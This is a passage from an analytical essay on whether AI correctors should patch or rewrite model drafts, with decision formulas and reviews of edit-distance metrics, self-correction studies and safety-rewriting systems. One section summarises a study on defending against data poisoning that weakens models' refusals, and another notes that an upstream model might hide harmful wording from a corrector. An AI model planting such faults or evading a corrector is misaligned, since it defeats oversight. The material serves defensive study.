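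Even a single sentence can go wrong in this way. In Kobayashi and colleagues' data, a learner wonders whether people with a hereditary disease should "keep it a secret of infrom their relatives". One system wrote "Does someone who suffers from this disease keep it a secret from their relatives?" When annotators judged its edits individually, they accepted them all and ranked this version first. When they judged the whole sentence in context, they ranked it last. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute such cases to a lack of fluency in context, but this version also drops the learner's question of whether to keep the secret or tell the family. Another version, with "or inform", kept that choice and ranked first both times.

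Opponents can answer that many of these faults need only a small repair. "Burglaries doubled this year" may falsely suggest a crime wave, and adding "from two to four" corrects this. *Beware of deception* (2023) trained a model to repair half-truths by editing the claim itself. Two annotators rated 100 of its edits from 1 to 3, where 1 meant it edited the wrong part, 2 meant it edited the right part incorrectly, and 3 meant the edit was correct. The average was 2.3. The model usually found the right part but often failed to fix it, even though it was editing single claims rather than long arguments.

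*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies editing to longer arguments. Its fluency standard requires only that an edit fit the surrounding sentence and add no grammatical errors. This is a sensible test of a single edit, but it doesn't show that several acceptable edits together produce an acceptable argument, which is the problem in the example about the hereditary disease.

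A model that rewrites freely still has to recognise the fault. If it can't recognise that combining warfarin and ibuprofen is dangerous, it will repeat the recommendation in better prose. A model that detects the weak argument about advertising may invent a stronger one, with evidence the author never had. If the fault affects the whole text, even a minimal edit may be large. These examples rule out a fixed limit on the size of an edit.

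### Faults the corrector cannot see

A corrector that patches a draft keeps any fault it fails to recognise. A rewriter puts its understanding of the draft into new words, so a fault that depends on the exact wording may disappear even if no one has noticed it. The rewrite of the Eiffel Tower sentence accidentally dropped the height, and a rewriter could drop a hidden fault in the same way. This matters for oversight if an upstream model might put something harmful into its wording that the corrector would not recognise.

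The best evidence comes from rewriting training data, not answers to users. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) studied poisoned data, in which someone has planted examples to make a model trained on it misbehave. They had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite every example, poisoned or not, and then trained four models on the rewritten data: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

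Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average across five kinds of poisoning. Three versions of plain rewriting reduced the success rate to between 40% and 43%, and showing the rewriter similar harmless examples reduced it to 30.7%. The best defence that left the training data unchanged reduced it to 49%. Rewriting harmless training data usually did not reduce the resulting models' general abilities, although two of the four rewriting methods slightly lowered one model's average performance.

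In a second experiment, the poisoning weakened models' refusals of harmful requests in general. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 72% of such requests after training on the poisoned data and 73% after training on a paraphrased version, so paraphrasing didn't help. Rewriting with harmless examples lowered compliance to 33%, still far above the 2% measured before the poisoning. Paraphrasing probably failed because it preserves meaning, including any harm in that meaning. Similarly, a rewriter that doesn't know the right date for the Eiffel Tower will reword the sentence as "Completed in 1899" and keep the error.

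These results don't transfer easily to a model that corrects answers. Halloran and Bhatt measured how the trained models behaved, not whether each rewritten text was still accurate. Losing a detail from one training example among thousands can have little effect, but a user relies on the details of the single answer they receive. The study also didn't include a corrector that makes minimal edits, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit requires a complete rewrite.

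A rewriter can also add faults to any sentence. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a fault that the corrector cannot see, and rewriting removes 60% of these faults. In 1,000 drafts, that removes 6 faults. If rewriting also introduces a new fault into 2% of drafts, it adds 20. Rewriting every draft would then be worthwhile only if a hidden fault did more than three times as much harm as an added one.

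## The case for fitting the edit to the fault

A corrector can fix a wrong date by changing one word, but advice that overlooks a dangerous drug interaction may need a new opening and a different order. Supporters of the third view conclude from both examples that no fixed edit size is right. They want the corrector to look at the fault before deciding whether to keep, patch, rewrite or withhold the draft.

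Comparisons of patching with regeneration also support fitting the edit to the fault, because neither method is always better. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) updates summaries when the facts behind them change. Refilling only the suspect words worked well on a set of dialogue summaries that were still mostly usable. On another set, where later events called for broader changes, regenerating the whole summary was more faithful. Results for code are also mixed. In *Solvita* (2026), patching solved more competitive-programming problems than starting again, while *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025) found regenerating whole files more reliable for moving software to a different type of processor.

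### When an edit is worth making

Suppose a corrector suspects a passage. Let p be the probability that the passage is faulty, g the gain from repairing it if it is, and h the harm from disturbing it if it is sound. The corrector should edit when

p × g > (1 − p) × h

which is the same as p > h / (g + h).

If a needless change does as much harm as a repair does good, the corrector should edit any passage that is more likely faulty than not. For a drug dose, a repair might do nine times as much good as a needless rewording does harm, so the corrector should edit if the chance of a fault is above 10%. In a contract, a harmless-looking rewording can change someone's obligations. If that does four times as much harm as fixing a clumsy phrase does good, the corrector should be at least 80% sure the phrase is faulty before editing it.

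Repairs can fail, so g has to include the chance of success. A repair worth 10 points that works 60% of the time has a g of 6, provided a failed attempt does no further damage.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a similar formula for a model that revises its own answers:

utility = P(wrong answer becomes right) − λ × P(right answer becomes wrong) − η × cost of revising

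λ is the weight given to spoiling a correct answer relative to fixing a wrong one, and η is the weight given to computing time. Zhang's experiments use λ = 1 and η = 0, so they don't show how a more cautious operator would choose differently.

### How large the edit should be

A larger edit reaches more of the fault, which raises the gain. It also puts more sound text at risk, which raises the harm. *ConWriter* (2026), a system for writing long stories, expresses this trade-off as a sum to minimise:

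distance from the draft + μ × remaining violations + ν × remaining uncertainty

The weights μ and ν control how much rewriting a fault can justify. No program can search every possible text for the minimum, so the system rewrites suspect sentences and checks the scene again.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A draft has 20 sentences, and removing its fault gains 10 points. Rewriting a sound sentence has a 5% chance of spoiling it, which would lose 4 points, so each such rewrite loses 0.2 points on average. Withholding the draft removes the fault but loses 8 points, because the user goes without a useful answer. The percentage given for each edit is its chance of removing the fault.

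| Action | Wrong date | Misleading recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the draft | 0 | 0 |
| Patch one sentence | 90%: 9.0 | 10%: 1.0 |
| Rewrite its paragraph (4 other sentences) | 92%: 9.2 − 0.8 = 8.4 | 50%: 5.0 − 0.8 = 4.2 |
| Rewrite everything (19 other sentences) | 95%: 9.5 − 3.8 = 5.7 | 90%: 9.0 − 3.8 = 5.2 |
| Withhold the draft | 10 − 8 = 2.0 | 10 − 8 = 2.0 |

The corrector should patch the date and rewrite the whole answer that contains the misleading recommendation. If no edit removes the recommendation more than 15% of the time, it would be best to withhold that answer.

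The table assumes that the corrector is certain of the fault. If it isn't, the best size of edit also depends on p. With these numbers, the best choice for the misleading recommendation is to keep the draft when p is below about 17%, patch it between 17% and 20%, rewrite the paragraph between 20% and 75%, and rewrite the whole draft when p is above 75%. For the date, a patch is best whenever p is above about 2%. A full rewrite needs stronger evidence than a patch because it does more damage if the suspicion is wrong.

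On this account, the other two views are special cases. It makes sense to always edit minimally if faults are isolated and sound text is easy to spoil, and to always rewrite if faults spread through the text and the corrector rarely damages anything.

### Detection, localisation and repair

To use the rule, a corrector has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) treats these as three separate abilities. Li gave three models 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and kept the solutions with wrong answers. Each model then judged whether its own solutions were correct. In separate trials, it tried to fix them, either unaided or using its own attempt to locate the error as a hint.

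| Model | Right at first | Errors | Errors detected | Fixed unaided | Fixed with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

The two weaker models fixed a larger share of their own errors than DeepSeek did. Li explains this with an "error depth" hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer errors but the ones that remain are deeper. An arithmetic slip is shallow, and a second look may catch it, while misreading the problem is deep because every later step follows from the misreading. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Up to three rounds of checking and solving again raised GPT-3.5's success rate to 68% and Claude's to 61%, while DeepSeek's reached only 20%.

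A corrector can patch a shallow error, but it has to redo most of the solution to remove a deep one. If the hypothesis is right, a stronger upstream model would leave its corrector fewer errors, but a larger share of them would need a rewrite.

The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek fixed 5 of its 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 6% to 35%, which covers the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors. DeepSeek's classification can't cover all 30, since no whole number out of 30 rounds to the reported 44% for misread problems. (The percentages would fit a sample of nine.)

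Newer models don't show a consistent pattern. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate at first. On logic puzzles with easily checked answers, their figures imply that Gemini fixed all of its few errors, while the other models fixed between 50% and 74% of theirs. On open-ended questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, Gemini fixed only about 9%, and the others fixed between 14% and 24%. How easily a model can check an answer seems to matter at least as much as how strong the model is.

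In Li's other results, Claude 3 Haiku detected 15 errors but fixed 43, so it fixed at least 28 that it had failed to detect when asked. This supports the argument that rewriting can remove faults the corrector doesn't recognise. The hints roughly halved the success rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude. Li concludes that they hurt all three models, but DeepSeek fixed eight errors with hints and five without. A corrector that patches the wrong place may therefore do worse than one that starts again.

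Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. A model that labeled every solution wrong would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to label solutions wrong. The decision rule also needs the false-alarm rate, because false alarms put sound text at risk.

### Systems that choose what to do

Some systems already use evidence about the fault to choose the repair. In *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026), a language model writes planning programs that must coordinate with other parties, for example over orders and supplies. The system runs each program briefly against a trusted partner and checks, among other things, whether the program's orders move in the right direction when prices change. Based on the results, it accepts the program, patches the code, or corrects the underlying mathematical formulation and generates new code. On 40 test scenarios, its programs matched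 the reference objective 93% of the time, compared with 66% for a system that tested programs only in isolation. The two systems differed in both the evidence they collected and how they made repairs, so the gain can't be credited to the choice of edit size alone.

PolicyMem, which Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, introduced in September 2026, does something similar for unsafe answers. It works in four steps:

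1. **Assess.** An assessor reads the user's query and the draft and scores the draft against each safety policy. If its overall verdict is "safe", the user gets the draft unchanged.
2. **Rewrite.** If the verdict is "unsafe", a second model receives the query, the draft and the text of the highest-scoring policies. It writes a new answer that should remove the violations and keep the acceptable content.
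3. **Reassess.** The same assessor checks the new answer. If it still finds a violation, the rewriter tries again, guided by the policies that now score highest.
4. **Refuse.** If the answer still fails when the rounds run out, the user gets a fixed refusal.

The policy scores come from geometry. The system turns the query and draft into a vector z of length 1 in a space with 256 dimensions, and represents each policy by eight perpendicular directions in that space, collected in a matrix U. The policy's score is

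e = ‖Uᵀz‖²

This score is the squared length of the part of z that lies along the policy's directions. It ranges from 0, when the draft has nothing in common with the policy, to 1. The final verdict depends only on a summary of these scores, such as the highest score and the average.

Bei and colleagues built the rewriter from Qwen2.5-3B and had two other models, o3 and GPT-5.2, grade single rewrites from 1 to 4. Averaged over five benchmarks, the rewrites scored 3.98 for safety, 3.50 for preserving legitimate information and 2.84 for helpfulness. About 77% scored at least 3 on every measure that applied. Without the special training, the same model scored lower for safety (2.59) and helpfulness (2.26) but slightly higher for preservation (3.65). The preservation scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the judges gave full marks whenever the draft contained nothing legitimate to keep.

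In the full loop, 99.1% of flagged drafts passed after one rewrite and only 0.1% ended in refusal. But the assessor that passed them had also selected the rewriter's training examples, so the rewriter had learned to satisfy that assessor. The outside judges' 77% is a better guide to quality, although it measures more than safety.

PolicyMem only partly follows the third view. It can keep, rewrite or withhold a draft, but it has no separate patching action, so a draft with one bad sentence goes through the same rewriter as one that is dangerous throughout. The rewriter determines how much to preserve, as does Ji and colleagues' Aligner, which learns to copy good answers and change bad ones.

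### When the corrector misjudges the fault

A corrector can misjudge how large an edit to make. It may fix a symptom and leave the cause, or rewrite a sound answer because of a false alarm. In PolicyMem, a dangerous draft never reaches the rewriter if the assessor approves it.

Models often locate their own errors in the wrong place. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models had to identify the exact token (a word or part of a word) where they went wrong, they chose a later point than stronger models did in 58% of cases. They tended to miss the root cause, so a patch at the chosen point would have left that cause uncorrected.

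Zhang used small classifiers to decide when 29 open models should revise their answers, based on a model's confidence and the format of its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, the classifier left accuracy at 56%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 84%. Zhang also chose, for each pairing of model and task, whether to keep every first answer, revise every answer or use the classifier. In 10 of 82 pairings, the chosen policy did worse than keeping every first answer. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

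Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, calculate how well a detector must pick out wrong answers for revision to help. If 74% of answers are right at first, and revision repairs 28% of the wrong ones it touches but spoils 96% of the right ones, the detector must flag wrong answers at almost ten times the rate at which it flags right ones. Otherwise, revising does more harm than good. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B. The smallest models made many errors that a better choice of which answers to revise could have fixed, but their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The larger models gave better signals but rarely changed an answer's content, so even a perfect choice of which answers to revise would have added at most about 3.6 percentage points over the better of always revising and never revising.

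These models were reconsidering their own answers without new evidence. A separate corrector with search results or a list of rules has more information, so it might still choose well. But the figures show that a fixed policy can beat a model that chooses poorly, so an operator should compare any model that chooses against both always editing and never editing.

A corrector can also limit the damage from bad edits by comparing versions before it delivers one. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026) does this for prompts that generate images. It keeps a repair only if the new image scores higher than the old one, and otherwise goes back to the original. This protects against bad edits as far as the score is reliable, but it can't supply a good edit that the corrector never tried.

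### The questions that divide the three views

The decision rule is compatible with all three views. Their supporters disagree about the values of p, g and h, and about whether a corrector can estimate them well enough to choose for itself:

- Does a small edit distance show that a corrector has kept the meaning of the original? If it doesn't, limiting the number of changed words may protect the wrong thing.
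- How much correct content does a model damage when it revises a whole document?
- Do smaller repairs make a program less likely to work, or more?
- Can small edits remove a factual error along with everything that depends on it?
- How much useful help does a user lose when a corrector makes an unsafe answer safe?
- Can developers train a corrector to leave good text alone, and can they test whether it knows when to? If not, someone has to set the size of the edit in advance.

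## Whether edit distance measures faithfulness

A correction is faithful if it removes the fault without changing the meaning of anything else. No program can compute that directly, so researchers usually measure how much of the wording changed and treat a small change as a good sign. This works surprisingly well for short program repairs, but it can be badly misleading for prose and for documents full of figures.

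### What the measures count

Gao and colleagues score how much of a draft their factual editor keeps with the formula

preservation = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

where x is the draft, y is the revision and Lev is edit distance in characters. An unchanged draft scores 1. The score falls to 0 once the number of edits reaches the number of characters in the draft.

They then multiply this score by a human rating of whether the revision keeps the draft's intent. "Completely" counts as 1, while "somewhat" and "not at all" count as 0. A revision that changes the intent even partly therefore scores 0, and one that keeps it still loses points for every character it changes.

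To judge whether a revision preserves "intent", raters are told to compare the type and amount of information and ignore differences in factual detail. In one example for raters, two passages about Britain's National Health Service give its budget as £176.5 billion and £118 billion, and the correct rating is "very similar". Ignoring such differences makes sense for a system meant to correct facts, and Gao and colleagues check separately whether evidence supports the revision. But a corrector can then replace one wrong number with another and get nearly full marks for preservation.

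Translation researchers count words instead of characters. Matthew Snover and colleagues introduced Translation Edit Rate (TER) in 2006:

TER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / number of words in the reference

A shift moves a run of words to another place and counts as one edit, however long the run is. The reference is normally a human translation, but a researcher who wants to measure preservation can use the draft instead. The free rewrite of the Eiffel Tower sentence took 10 word edits by ordinary edit distance, but it takes 8 under TER because moving "the Eiffel Tower" to the middle of the sentence is a single shift. The draft has 17 words, so the TER is 8/17, or 0.47.

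A raw distance is unfair to a corrector whose draft needed a lot of work. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, deal with this by subtracting the size of the smallest repair:

excess edit distance = d(output, input) − d(minimal repair, input)

Here d is the edit distance in tokens, divided by the number of tokens in the longer text. In a program, the tokens are keywords, names, operators and punctuation marks. The excess is 0 when the corrector changes as much as the smallest repair does, and positive when it changes more.

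Yang and colleagues use two other measures for program repair. Average edit distance (AED) is the mean number of character edits between the faulty program and the patched one. Code consistency rate (CCR) is the share of lines in the patched program that also occur in the faulty one, averaged over programs. They calculate both only for patches that pass the tests, after removing comments and standardising the spacing.

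Replacing "break" with "continue" in a faulty loop takes eight character edits but only one token edit. If the program has ten lines, its CCR is 0.9, because nine of the lines in the patched program were in the original. However, CCR doesn't penalize deletions, so a patch that only deletes five of the ten lines scores a perfect 1.

ERRANT, the scoring program from grammar correction, can penalise a small change that is wrong, because it compares each edit with a reference answer.

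Embedding similarity drops the counting of edits altogether. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Texts on the same subject with similar content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. This is useful because a paraphrase can score well, but a text with one wrong figure can score well too.

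### A wrong date with a perfect score

Take the draft sentence again, which gives 1899 as the year in which workers finished the tower. One corrector changes the year to 1889, which is right. Another changes it to 1879, which is also one digit away and still wrong. A third fixes the date and rewords the sentence:

> The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, stands 330 metres high and was built for a World's Fair.

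The paraphrase keeps every true fact in the 88-character draft and takes 17 character edits or 4 word edits. The excess distance below is calculated with each word as a token.

| Measure | Correct date | Wrong date | Faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Preservation (Gao and colleagues' formula) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| TER, with the draft as reference | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
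| Excess edit distance | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| F0.5 against the one-digit repair | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| True statements | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

All the distance measures give the right date and the wrong date the same score, and rank the false sentence above the true paraphrase. F0.5 scores the right date higher than the wrong one, but only because someone has supplied a reference correction. It still gives the paraphrase a score much closer to that of the false sentence than to that of the correct repair, because it counts "completed", "stands" and "high" as wrong edits.

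Multiplying by the human rating would not help. The sentence with the wrong date still gives a date, a height and a purpose, so a rater following the instructions would say it keeps the intent completely.

The last row follows *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which splits a text into short statements with one piece of information each and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that the source supports. It ranks all three corrections correctly.

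Min and colleagues' score can miss omissions. The free rewrite that dropped the tower's height scores 100% because both of its statements are true. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures precision and not recall. To detect the omission, a tester would also have to check how many of the draft's true statements survived. The rewrite kept one of the two, the World's Fair, and lost the height. The score also weights every statement equally, which is tolerable for a biography but less so for a prescription, where the dose matters more than the colour of the tablet.

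### Programmers usually prefer the smaller patch

Edit distance can have obvious counterexamples, such as the invented case of the wrong date, and still measure faithfulness correctly most of the time. Studies of code suggest that it often does.

Zhu and colleagues inserted one or two small bugs into each of a set of working Python functions, such as a shifted list index or a "<" in place of a "<=", so that undoing the bugs gives a small repair known to work. Language models then repaired the functions. Three developers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing which model had written them. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same function and passed all its tests. The developers judged which was easier to review and which preserved the original more faithfully.

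Excluding ties and pairs with no majority, excess edit distance matched the choice of most developers in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. The developers were unanimous on 77 pairs for ease of review and 89 for faithfulness. A measure of added complexity, which counts new branches and nesting, matched the developers' choices only about 70% of the time.

These impressive figures validate only ordinary edit distance, scaled for length, as a way to choose between two repairs of one bug. Both repairs in a pair start from the same faulty function, so the formula subtracts the same minimal repair from each, which cannot change which one scores lower. The study doesn't test whether subtracting the minimal repair makes scores comparable between bugs, which is the purpose of the subtraction.

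The tests had also removed the programming equivalent of the 1879 sentence before any developer saw it. The developers were therefore choosing between two repairs that worked, and in that situation "more faithful" means almost the same as "less changed".

To check whether a large excess always indicates over-editing, one annotator examined 100 repairs that passed their tests despite a large excess. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid fixes that differed from the expected one, and could not decide about 4. Valid alternative fixes therefore made up 17.7% of the 96 clear cases.

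Yang and colleagues ran a similar study on 50 bugs from real Java projects. Three annotators with doctorates in computer science saw two patches for each bug and chose the more reasonable one, assuming that both passed the tests. The first round used random pairs, and the second used only pairs on which the measure under study disagreed with at least one simple count of patch size. The table gives the agreement between each measure and the annotators as an F1 score averaged over the three annotators, where guessing would score about 0.5.

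| Measure | Random pairs | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AED (character edits) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CCR (unchanged lines) | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Number of changed lines | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Number of changed tokens | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Character edit distance still performed well on the hard pairs, while the simple counts did no better than chance. Counting changed lines may have failed because a line with one altered character adds as much to the count as a line the model rewrote completely.

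The result for tokens is odder, because Zhu and colleagues' measure also counts tokens and predicted people's choices very well. The studies used different languages, bugs and ways of selecting pairs. Yang and colleagues' count also adds insertions to deletions, so replacing a token counts twice. These differences don't obviously explain so large a gap, and it would be unwise to assume that every measure of patch size is adequate.

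The instructions also partly favoured small patches, since they told annotators to prefer the patch that kept the original intent and avoided unnecessary changes. Some agreement between edit distance and the annotators' choices is therefore unsurprising, although the other measures of patch size still matched those choices poorly.

CodeBLEU, a common score for generated code, looks more sophisticated than edit distance but can do worse at measuring the size of a change. It rewards shared runs of tokens and program structure. Zhu and colleagues show two cases in which o4-mini fixed a bug with a small patch but renamed some variables nearby, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU rated GPT-4.1's repair as the smaller change, because renaming a variable breaks up many runs of tokens, while rewriting a statement can leave long runs around it intact. In other cases, CodeBLEU rated a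 model's repair as smaller than the known minimal one.

### Documents where one character carries the meaning

Edit distance agrees less closely with human judgment for prose. In Gao and colleagues' data, the automatic preservation score correlates with the human ratings at 0.62, so it accounts for about 38% of the variation in them. On answers to factual questions, two older editing systems had almost identical preservation scores by edit distance, 39.1% and 39.6%, but raters said that one kept the intent completely in 16% of cases and the other in 26%.

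The most direct evidence against generic measures comes from Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They had models edit documents from 52 fields, including recipes, accounts and sheet music, and then reverse the edits, so a perfect model would return the original document. They scored the results with a separate program for each field, which extracts the document's contents and compares them with the original's.

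For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and gives them 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot. Changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms or reordering the ingredients doesn't lower it. Edit distance counts the first change as the smallest, at one character, although it is the only one that alters the recipe.

Laban and colleagues then compared these scores with several generic ones on 9,851 of the returned documents. They looked separately at about 4,600 harder cases, in which the returned document was within 20% of the original's length, so that a measure could not do well just by detecting missing text. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means two measures rank the documents in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

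| Generic measure | Correlation on harder cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 0.47 |
| Edit distance | about 0.40 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.28 |

Even GPT-5.4, which read both documents and rated how closely their meanings matched, explained only about 22% of the variance in the field-specific scores on the harder cases. On the full sample, it explained about 40% (a correlation of 0.63). A newer model may judge better. BERTScore was at a particular disadvantage because it reads only the first 512 tokens, and most of the documents had between 2,000 and 5,000.

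Edit distance tended to mark documents down for harmless changes of form, while embeddings and model judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Overrating a document is more dangerous than underrating it when the corrector handles doses, prices or dates, yet people usually propose embeddings and model judges to fix the crudeness of edit distance.

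This comparison treats the field-specific programs as the standard of truth, but the researchers who wrote them also chose the weights, and someone else might reasonably give a recipe's steps 60%. The low correlations show that generic measures disagree with these programs. The butter example makes it plausible that the programs are usually right, but the comparison did not include human readers.

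In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collect similar failures from writing assistants. One assistant writes 273 kelvin for an experiment that took place at 298, a two-character difference that someone must check against the laboratory's records. Another drops the first four words of "Some studies suggest that vibe coding reduces cognitive load", which turns the sentence into a flat assertion. A third replaces X-ray diffraction, which reveals crystal structure, with scanning electron microscopy, which shows surfaces. In a fourth case, an improvement that "enables" a model to grow becomes a result of that growth. The researchers report that BERTScore stays high even though cause and effect are reversed.

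They chose these cases to motivate a measure of their own, which gives more weight to edits that take more thought, so the cases don't show how often such failures happen. Edit distance did better in their data than in their examples. In records of people revising a model's suggestions, ordinary edit distance had a rank correlation of 0.68 with editing time, and their own measure had one of 0.79. BERTScore's was −0.55, because more similar texts tended to take less time to edit. Edit distance is evidently a fair guide to how much work a revision takes, but a person can spend a long time rewording a sentence without changing what it means.

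One-word errors aren't rare. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported statements from PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant. In a third of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted a specific number, date or name. One biography called a baseball player "Pitcher of the Year" when he had been Pitcher of the Week. A corrector could introduce or remove that error by changing one word.

### What a small distance can establish

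Edit distance worked well on code because Zhu and colleagues had tests showing that each repair was correct, and they knew a tiny repair existed because they had inserted the bugs themselves. In 92% of the functions, that tiny repair changed at most two tokens. If a two-token repair works and a model changes forty tokens, most of the other changes probably had nothing to do with the bug.

The same procedure works on the Eiffel Tower sentence for anyone who knows the right year. They can first reject 1879, then use edit distance to choose between the one-digit repair and the paraphrase. For someone who doesn't know the year, edit distance doesn't help with the more important choice of whether to reject 1879.

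A small edit distance is good evidence about the words the corrector left alone, but almost none about the words it changed. If only the date differs, the height and the World's Fair are still there, but the new date needs a separate check. A large distance shows only that there are more changes to check.

Even when a small repair exists, it may not be the only one. Changing "in" to "by" would also correct the draft, giving "finished by 1899", which is true because the tower was ten years old by then. This one-word edit has an excess of 0, but it is plainly a worse correction than giving the right year. Code has a milder version of this problem. When Zhu and colleagues trained models to make small repairs and tested them on new kinds of bug, 8.5% of the correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the repair assumed to be minimal.

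For most prose, nobody knows in advance how small a correction can be. Gao and colleagues estimated this by editing 30 model answers themselves until evidence supported every statement. Their careful versions had a preservation score of 88%. A corrector that scored 97% on the same answers would probably have left some false statements in place, so its higher score would not make it more faithful. They also point out that a completely misguided draft needs large changes, which greatly lower the score even if the new version is what the reader needed.

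## What whole-document revision does to content that was right

The worked example of fitting an edit to its fault used an invented 5% chance that rewriting a sound sentence would spoil it. If the true chance is near zero, a corrector has little reason to limit its edits, but if it is much higher than 5%, rewriting a whole text to fix one fault is hard to defend. Two studies from 2026 come closest to measuring this damage. In one, models revised students' essays. In the other, they reworked professional documents and then tried to restore the originals. Neither study asked a model to remove a known fault from a text, so both provide only indirect evidence about correction.

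### Essays revised by students and by models

In 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The students' second drafts show how people responded to the same comments.

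To measure changes in meaning, the researchers took the embedding vector of each draft and used principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to the two dimensions along which the essays differed most. Each draft is then a point on a plane, and revising it moves the point. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been.

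They also compared vocabulary. Let P and Q be the shares of the first and second drafts that each word makes up, and let M be the average of P and Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of shares departs from another. The result is 0 if both drafts use the same words equally often, and it grows as the reviser replaces more of them. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3.

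Each model worked under five instructions. In the table, "shift" is movement on the map and "vocabulary" is the divergence. The models had the expert's comments in every row except the grammar row.

| Instruction | What the prompt asked for | Change |
|---|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay | Vocabulary 0.48 for Claude; above 0.7 for many of GPT-5 mini's essays |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length | Shift 0.23 to 0.31; vocabulary 0.57 to 0.62 |
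| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar | Shift 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini |
| Completion | Treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay | Vocabulary 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth | Shift 0.20 to 0.38 |

Abdulhai and colleagues describe their "minimal" instruction as a request for only the necessary corrections, and they conclude that models make large changes even then. But the prompt in their appendix tells the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which leaves it free to change anything but the length. Claude changed more vocabulary under this prompt (0.57) than when told to revise the essay (0.48). So the "minimal" results show what models do when asked to rewrite, and they provide very little evidence about whether models can edit minimally.

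The grammar prompt is the better test, and the models did fairly well on it. Without the expert's comments, Gemini's shift was 0.039 under the grammar prompt and 0.347 under the rewrite prompt. GPT-5 mini's shifts were 0.051 and 0.240. Naming a narrow kind of fault in the prompt, in this case grammar, reduced the shift by about 80% to 90%.

### A grammar edit that reversed the argument

Small average shifts can hide serious errors. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Given the grammar instruction, Claude changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the reason now supports the opposite view. Claude also dropped the word "perhaps" and added a claim that was not in the student's passage, that tension over the cars would last until production costs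 fell.

Neither of the study's measures is good at detecting this. Swapping "perks" and "cons" in the student's sentence would reverse the claim but leave every word count the same, so the vocabulary divergence would be exactly 0. Embeddings also handle reversed claims poorly, as the comparison of similarity measures showed. They can also register a change of style as a change of meaning, and reducing them to two dimensions discards much of what the vectors contain. The map is good evidence that the models pushed essays in a common direction. It can't show how many essays ended up with a different thesis, and neither can the examples of changed claims, because the researchers selected them.

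The expert's comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model given them and told to revise for grammar had conflicting instructions. With a second embedding model, the measured shift under the grammar prompt roughly tripled when the comments were added, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Some of the apparent over-editing was probably an attempt to follow the comments.

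The students had the same comments and changed less, so the comments can't fully explain how much the models changed. But a student who ignored half the comments would also score as having changed little. Nobody judged which second drafts were better. The study also used small models, which the companies have since replaced.

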